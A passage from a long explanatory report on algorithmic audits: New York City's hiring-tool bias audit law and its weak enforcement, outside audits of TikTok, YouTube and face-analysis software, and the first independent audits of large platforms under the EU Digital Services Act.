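Real audits have the same weakness. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published under the law and found that 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Of the impact ratios for which the researchers could calculate limits, 70% might have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Auditors could easily narrow this uncertainty by also publishing the selection rate of the unknown group, which the law does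 not require. If the auditor in DCWP's example had reported that the tool selected 120 of the 250 people in that group, at most 130 of them could have been rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary explains why and gives the group's number of applicants and selection rate. In DCWP's example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women. Their ratio of 0.79 is the only one in the example below 0.8, but the auditor could omit it because they make up less than 1% of the data. The lowest remaining ratio would be 0.81, for Black men. The exemption is reasonable because selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But the omitted ratios tend to belong to the same few groups, mainly Native Hawaiians, other Pacific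 Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Combining several years of data for these groups would be better than repeatedly leaving them out, at least while the tool stays the same.

Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. An employer can do this only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. No rule sets a minimum amount of data, and the companies in the pool can be hiring for different jobs. Suppose a large employer selects 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women, while a small one selects 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women. The small employer's ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.5. Together, the two employers selected 300 of 1,000 men and 285 of 1,000 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.95, and the small employer can post that figure on its website.

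Readers usually cannot tell when an audit uses data pooled from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all covering tools made by HireVue, contained many identical results. They thought the reports probably drew on the same analyses, perhaps because the employers had pooled their data, which the law allows. An applicant to one of these companies could not work out how much of the data came from that company's own hiring.

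An employer without enough data of its own can use test data. DCWP requires only an explanation of where the data came from. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. At least one auditor created scores for imaginary applicants with a random number generator. With enough applicants, random scores will be roughly equal for every group, and they don't show how the tool treats real applicants. Test data can be useful if the auditor runs realistic applications through the software itself, as researchers do when they vary only the name on a CV.

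### How many employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how many employers were following the law soon after it came into force. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask what they had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

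These numbers are low for software that surveys suggest is widespread, but they don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no known report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit but not published the result, or posted the report where nobody thought to look. If no notice can be found, the employer may be sending its notices by email. Only some of these explanations involve a breach, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

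The sample is also limited, because it came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, which favours professional jobs, and because the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. The main problem, though, is that nobody knows how many employers the law covers, and a larger or later sample would not solve that. Wright and colleagues suggest defining a tool by what it produces, such as a score or a ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also want employers to send their audits to a public registry. With both changes, an inspector who found scoring software in use and no audit in the registry would have evidence of a breach.

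Employers also have a motive to hide a bad result. The maximum fine for failing to publish one audit for a year is $547,500, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a far more expensive discrimination case. Some audit firms said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not reply to their questions, and may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

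Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This could be because employers held back bad audits or because most tools treated groups fairly evenly. Practitioners said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths line. They have seen unpublished audits, but they were speaking from experience rather than from a count.

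Gerchick and colleagues had a larger collection, covering July 2023 to early November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across a large share of audits. An even-handed tool will also often produce a low ratio by chance when it is tested on small groups, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate.

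Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding these audits, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replace each year's online report with the next. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, though the rules require employers to publish that date. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

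Some auditors also declared that a tool had "passed", although the law sets no standard for passing. One did so despite lacking demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Such a verdict could serve as audit-washing. The published counts are more useful because readers can at least check the arithmetic and see how many people are missing.

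### What auditors encountered

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* between July and December 2023. Some carried out audits, while others prepared companies for audits or advised them afterwards. They could describe what happens before a report appears, which no one can reconstruct from the published figures.

Getting the data was often the hardest part. The employer needs the audit, but the software company frequently holds the records and may not want to release them. Auditors encountered non-disclosure agreements, and one described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients were also reluctant, and one auditor said these clients handed over all their data only after the first results suggested a problem. Another client did not record sex or ethnicity because the information was sensitive, and wrongly concluded that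 its tool therefore could not be biased.

The rules also leave room for manipulation. One interviewee pointed out that the city offers so little guidance on choosing rows from a dataset that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick those that gave "stellar results". Nobody admitted to doing this, but auditors said that people in the business still guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, despite the ban. One client with no record of applicants' sex had assumed that half were women, since women make up about half of the US population. An impact ratio calculated from such data has no value, but readers can't distinguish it from a sound one in a published table.

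Practitioners disagreed about how close an auditor should be to a client. Some thought an auditor could help fix a problem and still be independent, and one had needed to improve clients' record-keeping before a proper audit was possible. Others thought anyone who gives such advice should not be called an auditor. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. DCWP's rule disqualifies anyone who works for the employer, so those audits do not meet the requirement.

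The interviewees also described benefits. Several said the law had given companies a reason to adopt wider practices for managing AI, such as better control of their data. One said clients went through something like "the stages of grief", from insisting that the data must be wrong to accepting the result. These accounts make it plausible that an audit can change what managers know and discuss. However, the accounts come from people who sell audits, and *Auditing Work* did not track what any client did next. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of auditing.

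### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

The New York State Comptroller audited how well DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Audit Report 2024-N-6, published in December 2025, found that DCWP had not designed or put in place an effective enforcement system, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The violations were not proven, and some companies may have had more than one, but the difference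 is large enough to suggest that DCWP's review missed a good deal. DCWP also largely failed to consult the city's technology office, although it had an arrangement to do so. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits, so the review could not have covered employers that hid their audits or never obtained one.

DCWP depended mainly on complaints to discover such employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools. Three quarters of their calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer instead. Even if every call got through, few applicants would be able to complain, because DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer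 has told them nothing about it.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the city's reply. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included tracking complaints properly, checking that employers renew their audits each year and sometimes asking for a demonstration of the tool.

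DCWP declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had found, though it might look into some. These refusals matter more than the promises because the employers hardest to catch are the ones that publish nothing and tell applicants nothing. It is also unclear whether DCWP can look for violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows this, but Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no such investigative powers.

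In 2026 Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of DCWP, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff. It now has a research and analytics division able to support complex investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. In an autumn speech, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). More staff would remove DCWP's stated reason for waiting for complaints, but would not change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves.

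Since January 2026, Illinois has treated an employer's use of AI as a civil rights violation if it has the effect of discriminating, and has banned the use of zip codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics. The Illinois law regulates outcomes, so an employer cannot satisfy it by publishing a table. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices to applicants and employees, but no bias audit. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test.

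### Whether any tool changed

The student survey, the interviews and the analysis of 116 audits document no case of someone changing a hiring tool because of a Local Law 144 audit. Such changes may have happened without being made public. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed some practitioners who advise clients on how to reduce bias, and a client that took the advice would have had no duty to say so.

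A change in impact ratios from one year's published audit to the next does not by itself show that the hiring tool has changed. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare the 13 reports from 2023 for which they could find a successor from 2024. Some of the later audits appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and others used newer data or a mixture. Without a version number or similar identifier, the researchers could not tell whether a different ratio reflected a change in the tool or only in the applicants. A rise from 0.75 to 0.85 could mean that the vendor had corrected a fault, that the mix of jobs had changed or that the auditor had selected the data differently. To separate these explanations, an auditor would have to run the old and new versions on the same set of applications.

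In the clearest documented response, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, in order to comply with the law. The tools presumably stayed the same for applicants in other places. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to have an effect in this way, by making employers consider whether they need a tool at all. Whether New York applicants are better off depends on how fairly the company's human recruiters treat them, and no law requires the company to publish impact ratios for its recruiters.

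## Auditing from outside, and how companies responded

Academic researchers and journalists can audit a system without being hired to do so. They choose their own question and standard, and they work with whatever they can observe, buy or request. The company cannot narrow the question or withhold the report, but it has no duty to respond to the findings.

### Methods that need no invitation

Matched inputs, like those in the housing studies, suit any product that the public can query or buy. A social media feed also depends on the account's history, so researchers create that history with simulated accounts, and the history they choose determines which question they can answer. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), bots ran 180 sessions a day on YouTube's French news section in the 12 weeks before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. The bots had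 no viewing history and never clicked, liked or searched, so the results show what YouTube offers a newcomer by default. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tests whether reading news elsewhere on the web affects YouTube's recommendations. Each simulated user starts with an empty browser profile, watches a sports video and visits 20 articles of one political or misinformation type. The researchers compare the user's recommendations before and after the reading. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Checkbox* that account settings or session length can change the conclusion of such audits.

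Scraping, which means using a program to copy public pages in bulk, can gather millions of posts or advertisements, but it shows what was available, which may differ from what any particular person saw. Volunteers can show what they actually saw by donating data from their own accounts. In 2020 the German research group AlgorithmWatch began recruiting people to install a browser extension that recorded the posts in their Instagram feeds, and about 1,500 did so. However, volunteers are rarely typical users, and their feeds contain posts by people who never agreed to take part.

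When code is public, outsiders can read it or, better, run it on thousands of test cases without using the live service. Journalists can also request government records, and a customer may share its data when the developer will not.

### A simulated-account study, step by step

TikTok's "For You" page suits this kind of audit because the app chooses nearly every video. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the page treated Democratic and Republican viewers alike. The preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the method at length.

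Each week from late April to early November 2024, the team opened 21 new accounts. Eighteen were partisan, with three Democratic and three Republican accounts in each of New York, Texas and Georgia. The other three, all in Georgia, had no political history and served as a comparison. Every phone reported a false location and connected through a server in its assigned state. According to the team's write-up, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, they ran these servers themselves because TikTok might have recognised commercial ones. They wiped every phone at the end of each week.

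On its first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with its party. The researchers had matched the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, so that neither side's accounts started with more popular channels. For the next six days, each account watched the videos TikTok recommended, ten at a time, with an hour's pause between batches to avoid detection.

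*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) added a check at this point, examining about 60 recommendations per account to confirm that TikTok had picked up the intended leaning. The researchers retrained the accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again. This avoids counting an account as conservative when TikTok never recognised it as such. It could also distort a comparison between parties, because TikTok's slowness to recognise an account as partisan is itself a finding.

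Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs and kept 323. TikTok detected and shut down some accounts, and others lost their internet connection. To keep the comparison fair, the team paired accounts of opposite parties from the same state and week, then dropped the later videos from the longer run so that both had the same number of recommended videos. Political content rose sharply after the first day and then faded, so a longer run would have contained a smaller share of it.

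Three language models then classified each available transcript, and the majority result determined whether the video was political and which side it favoured. Only 23% of the distinct videos had transcripts, but the researchers compared these with a large sample of the rest and found no significant difference in partisan mix.

The auditors then had to separate the effect of party from noise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) note in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that two accounts with identical histories still receive different recommendations. Comparing one Democratic account with one Republican account therefore proves little, however many videos each watches. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of accounts. Suppose that in one state, in one week, all three Republican accounts receive a larger share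 of agreeable videos than any of the three Democratic accounts. Six accounts can be split into two such groups in 20 ways, so if party made no difference, this result would occur by chance one week in 20. The probability of it occurring four weeks in a row would be one in 160,000.

The TikTok team used a more elaborate test based on the same principle. In each of the three states, they found a gap that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

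The researchers tested whether Republican videos were shown more because they were more popular. They drew videos at random, with each video's chance of selection proportional to its likes, and calculated the partisan balance of the result. They repeated this with shares, followers and other measures, for 48 versions in all. None produced a Republican tilt close to TikTok's, and most produced a Democratic tilt.

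### What simulated accounts can show about cause

The researchers chose what each account watched, so they can conclude that different viewing histories led to different feeds. They can less easily conclude that party caused the imbalance, because the Republican channels used for training belonged mostly to independent creators, while the Democratic ones more often belonged to officeholders. TikTok may have responded to a style of video that Republicans happened to use more, and matching channels by followers and likes would not remove that difference.

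The researchers acknowledge this and say they cannot tell whether anyone designed the imbalance or whether it emerged from how the system responds to users. TikTok may also rely on signals it does not publish. The study shows what TikTok served to new accounts that behaved in a certain way for a week, whereas real people skip videos, follow friends and stay for years.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that ordinary simulated-account audits cannot show whether an algorithm gives people more partisan material than they would have chosen themselves, because these audits contain no record of what a person would otherwise have watched. For their own study of YouTube, they selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 93 came from a group that watched mostly far-right news.

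For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions, with one taking the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar and the third a random video from the homepage. The researchers subtracted the average partisanship of each bot's suggested videos from that of the person's videos. If the person's videos average 0.15 on a scale of partisanship and the suggested ones 0.05, the researchers attribute the difference of 0.10 to the person's own preference.

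The difference was positive on average and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material, so following YouTube's suggestions led to less partisan viewing. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter's friend suggestions, similarly found that accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up in more homogeneous networks than accounts that followed them.

This design is a clear improvement, but YouTube's algorithm still influenced the baseline. The real viewers had been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so the videos they "chose" include some that YouTube had recommended. The YouTube results also don't contradict the TikTok ones, because a platform could show everyone milder content than they would pick for themselves and still treat one party's supporters better than the other's.

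### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best before-and-after evidence on outside audits concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ sold to software developers. The products have since changed, but they were retested by the same standard, which rarely happens.

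Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the official skin-type labels on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". They tested the products in April and May 2017. The table gives the error rates for each group in that test, and for darker-skinned women in a repeat test in August 2018.

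| Company | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

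An overall error rate would have hidden most of this. Microsoft's product was wrong about only 6.3% of all the faces in 2017. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each product's errors. *Gender Shades* reports that on the South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. That makes poor photographs a less likely explanation, although portraits from some African parliaments were less uniform than the European ones.

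In December 2017, the companies received a copy of the paper without company names. The named results became public in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in the first audit. Amazon and Kairos had overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%, compared with 4.4% or less at the other three. IBM reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%, from its own version of the test, but it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident.

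It seems very likely that the audit hastened these changes. The improvements were fast and concentrated on the group the audit had singled out, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. But a controlled experiment would have chosen at random which companies to name, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru chose large companies that offered the product. The follow-up added Amazon because police forces used its software. It added Kairos because the company had responded publicly to the first audit, which makes Kairos a poor example of a company that audit did not reach.

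More seriously, nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. Both had lower overall error rates in 2018 than IBM had in 2017, so they had not necessarily progressed slowly. With three companies in one group and two in the other, a single unusual company could also account for much of the difference.

A better score on one test does not make a product fair in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later examined 189 face recognition algorithms, including their performance on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. In June 2020, during nationwide protests against racism and police violence, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon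 and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The audit had helped campaigners make their case, but the protests make it impossible to say how much it contributed to these decisions. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender-guessing feature.

### Findings that led to a change, and some that did not

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. A hospital gave them the scores and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. Correcting the disparity would have raised the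 share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically for extra help from 18% to 47%.

Obermeyer's team took its finding to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed it in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they developed a version that predicted health as well as cost, which removed 84% of the bias by their measure. That figure comes from a trial on past data and doesn't show how many hospitals adopted a corrected version or whether more Black patients received care. New York's insurance and health regulators also wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, demanding that it stop using the software or show that the software was not discriminatory.

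Publicity was the main reason Twitter changed how it cropped photographs. The site used a model that predicted where people would look in a picture and cropped the preview around that point. In September 2020 users began posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and found that the preview often showed the white one. Twitter's researchers then tested the model systematically and found that it departed from an even choice by 8% in favour of women and by 4% in favour of white people. In May 2021 the company stopped cropping most single photographs in its mobile apps, and its researchers published the code. That August Twitter offered prizes for finding further faults, and the winner showed that the model also favoured younger, slimmer faces. Twitter kept the cropping change but dissolved the research team that had investigated the complaint in November 2022,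 after Elon Musk bought the company.

DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, used a risk profile to decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. It gave higher scores to younger students, vocational students and those living near their parents. None of these factors measures ethnicity, but in June 2023 Dutch journalists reported defence lawyers' accounts that nearly all the students the lawyers had represented in such cases had a migration background. The publicity led the education minister to suspend the profile. DUO held no data on students' origins, so the national statistics office had to supply figures before an outside organisation, Algorithm Audit, could measure the disparity. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, and in November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. This is one of the few cases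 in which a finding about a system led to a remedy for people who had never complained.

Amsterdam had already abandoned its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, when an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* made it widely known in June 2025. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. City staff tested it for bias before using it and found that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. They adjusted the training data, which reduced the problem. In a trial on live applications in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the trial and went back to relying on its caseworkers. That decision came from a first-party audit by a developer willing to accept a bad result,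 and the model's poor performance made it easier. The journalists checked the data and explained what had happened.

After other audits, the system stayed in use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used public records to examine COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says the audit revealed systemic racial bias. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. The maker replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because they rest on different standards of fairness, and no score can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Courts kept using the software, and Wisconsin's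 Supreme Court ruled that judges there could consider the scores if they received written warnings about the scores' limitations. An outside auditor has no authority to settle which standard should apply, and a company that disputes the auditor's standard can decline to change anything.

The TikTok study has so far led to more publicity than corrective action. In May 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development added it to its public monitor of AI incidents under the title *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections*, but an entry there does not require anyone to act.

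These cases do not show how often audits succeed, because audits that embarrass a company into action get more attention than those it ignores. The cases suggest that change is more likely when a fault is easy to demonstrate and easy to remove. Twitter could give up automatic cropping with little harm to its business, whereas recommendations are the core of a platform's business.

### Barriers to outside access

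Most platforms' terms of service forbid fake accounts and scraping. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking those terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sandvig and several other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal court held that the law did not make their planned research criminal. A company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract or close their accounts.

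In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used a browser extension to collect political advertisements. The company cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but Sam Levine, then a senior FTC official, wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. A month earlier, AlgorithmWatch had ended its Instagram project after Facebook told the group that it was breaking the terms of service. Facebook denied threatening to sue, but a small organisation may be unwilling to risk a lawsuit.

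Technical defences can stop an audit without legal action. TikTok increased its bot detection after 11 November 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues had to abandon their plan to continue the audit until after the presidential inauguration. These defences also protect users from spam and manipulation, so a platform has a good reason to use them even when they block research. But they make it hard for anyone to repeat an audit to see whether the system has changed. Companies can also withdraw access they once gave freely. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024.

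The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some of the access that had depended on companies' goodwill. This right applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can request data that is already public on the platform. For internal data, they must go through a vetting procedure, which opened in October 2025. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes these vetted researchers as a new kind of outside overseer.

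An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to protect the data. The project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections or public health, or the measures a platform takes against them. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, assesses the application and sends the request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. This process lets researchers study records that simulated accounts can't reach, such as the results of a platform's own experiments.

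A legal right still depends on enforcement, and the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, partly for obstructing researchers. Terzis and colleagues also say it is unclear how far the right extends beyond data to the infrastructure that runs the algorithms. An auditor who wants to change an input and watch the result may still need simulated accounts. These accounts can also help researchers check whether the data a platform supplies is complete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares the posts that simulated TikTok and Instagram users saw during election campaigns with what the platforms' official research tools return.

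Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 created no equivalent right and only required the regulator, Ofcom, to report on the subject and issue guidance. A 2025 law allows ministers to set up a scheme by regulation. The European right covers only very large platforms and search engines, so it does not help anyone who wants to audit hospital software, a welfare model or a hiring tool.

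## Independent audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to platform data and requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. Auditors working under Article 37 of the Act have far better access than outside researchers, because the platform must give them relevant data and answer their questions. But the platform also chooses and pays the auditor.

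### What Article 37 requires

The audit duty applies to the same services as the researchers' right, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers include American companies such as Meta and Google, Chinese ones such as AliExpress and Temu, and European ones such as Zalando (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The auditor must have expertise in risk management and the technical skill to audit algorithms.

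An audit covers dozens of duties. Some are narrow, such as confirming receipt of reports of illegal content. The broadest duties concern systemic risk. Each year a platform must assess the risks to society from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. It must then take measures to reduce those risks.

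The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and gives an overall opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to write an audit implementation report on what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken. The platform sends the reports to the European Commission and publishes a version without confidential material.

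The Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms, and it has the power to order changes and to fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The effect of the audits depends largely on whether the Commission uses them.

### Five techniques from financial auditing

The first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements. Solarova and colleagues list its five ways of gathering evidence, all inherited from financial auditing: inspection, observation, inquiry, confirmation and re-performance. An auditor might want to know, for example, whether a video feed stops profiling a user who has opted out.

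Inspection means examining records, settings or samples of code. The accounting firm EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender systems and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. Such a comparison can uncover important signals that the public description leaves out, but reading code doesn't reveal what the system will show a given user.

In an observation, the auditor watches someone else carry out a procedure, such as an engineer switching off profiling. The auditor would probably notice if the switch did nothing at all, but sees only one account at one moment, and the company may have chosen both.

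Inquiry means questioning people who should know the answers. Managers can be wrong about their own system, and the system's messages can also be inaccurate. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of accounts that had never commented on TikTok. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, the app's stated reason was that the user had commented on similar videos.

In confirmation, the auditor asks a third party for corroborating evidence, as a financial auditor does when asking a bank to confirm a company's balance. An auditor of a platform's feed has no equivalent third party to ask. An advertiser can confirm which data it sent to the platform, but it can't know what the platform's models inferred about a user.

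Re-performance comes closest to a test of behaviour, because the auditor carries out the procedure independently. For example, the auditor could switch profiling off and compare the recommendations before and after. Unlike the total of a column of figures, a feed changes as the user watches and as the company retrains the model, so one comparison shows only that the switch had some effect that day. Checking whether profiling stays off would take many accounts and several weeks, as in studies that use simulated accounts.

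EY's audit of Facebook confirmed that users could easily reach the setting for choosing a different feed. Campaigners had complained that the choice did not last, but the audit did not raise this as a problem, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over the interface and won. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta then introduced a new interface for Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands. The change came from a court order, although the auditor had been in a good position to find the problem.

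Auditors also have to sample, since they cannot check every post or removal decision. The Commission's detailed rules require them to justify the size and method of their samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) recommends random samples of posts from before moderation, to see what people upload, and from after it, to see what users encounter. Rare content requires large samples. If an auditor checks 300 random posts and finds none that are illegal, the true share could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a platform with 100 million new posts a day, 1% would be a million illegal posts a day.

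### The first round of reports

Nineteen providers published their first audits at the end of 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, carried out 17 of them. Albert reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that most opinions on the systemic risk duties were positive or positive with comments. Only X received any negative conclusions on these duties. In four other audits, those of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditor issued a disclaimer of opinion, meaning it declined to reach a conclusion.

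Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risk and had linked each risk it identified to a measure to address it. They rarely checked whether the platform had identified the right risks or whether the measures worked. Platforms must, for instance, assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. But Albert finds that they avoided deciding what counts as critical, which they would have had to do to say that a particular launch required an assessment.

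The auditors were equally reluctant to interpret the rest of the Act. EY audited Facebook against the text of the law and, where the law was vague, added what it called management's definition. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined a "timely" response to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. It counted a user as "frequently" posting illegal content from the seventh violation in a year, and then blocked the account's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts such definitions is checking whether a company complies with its own reading of the law.

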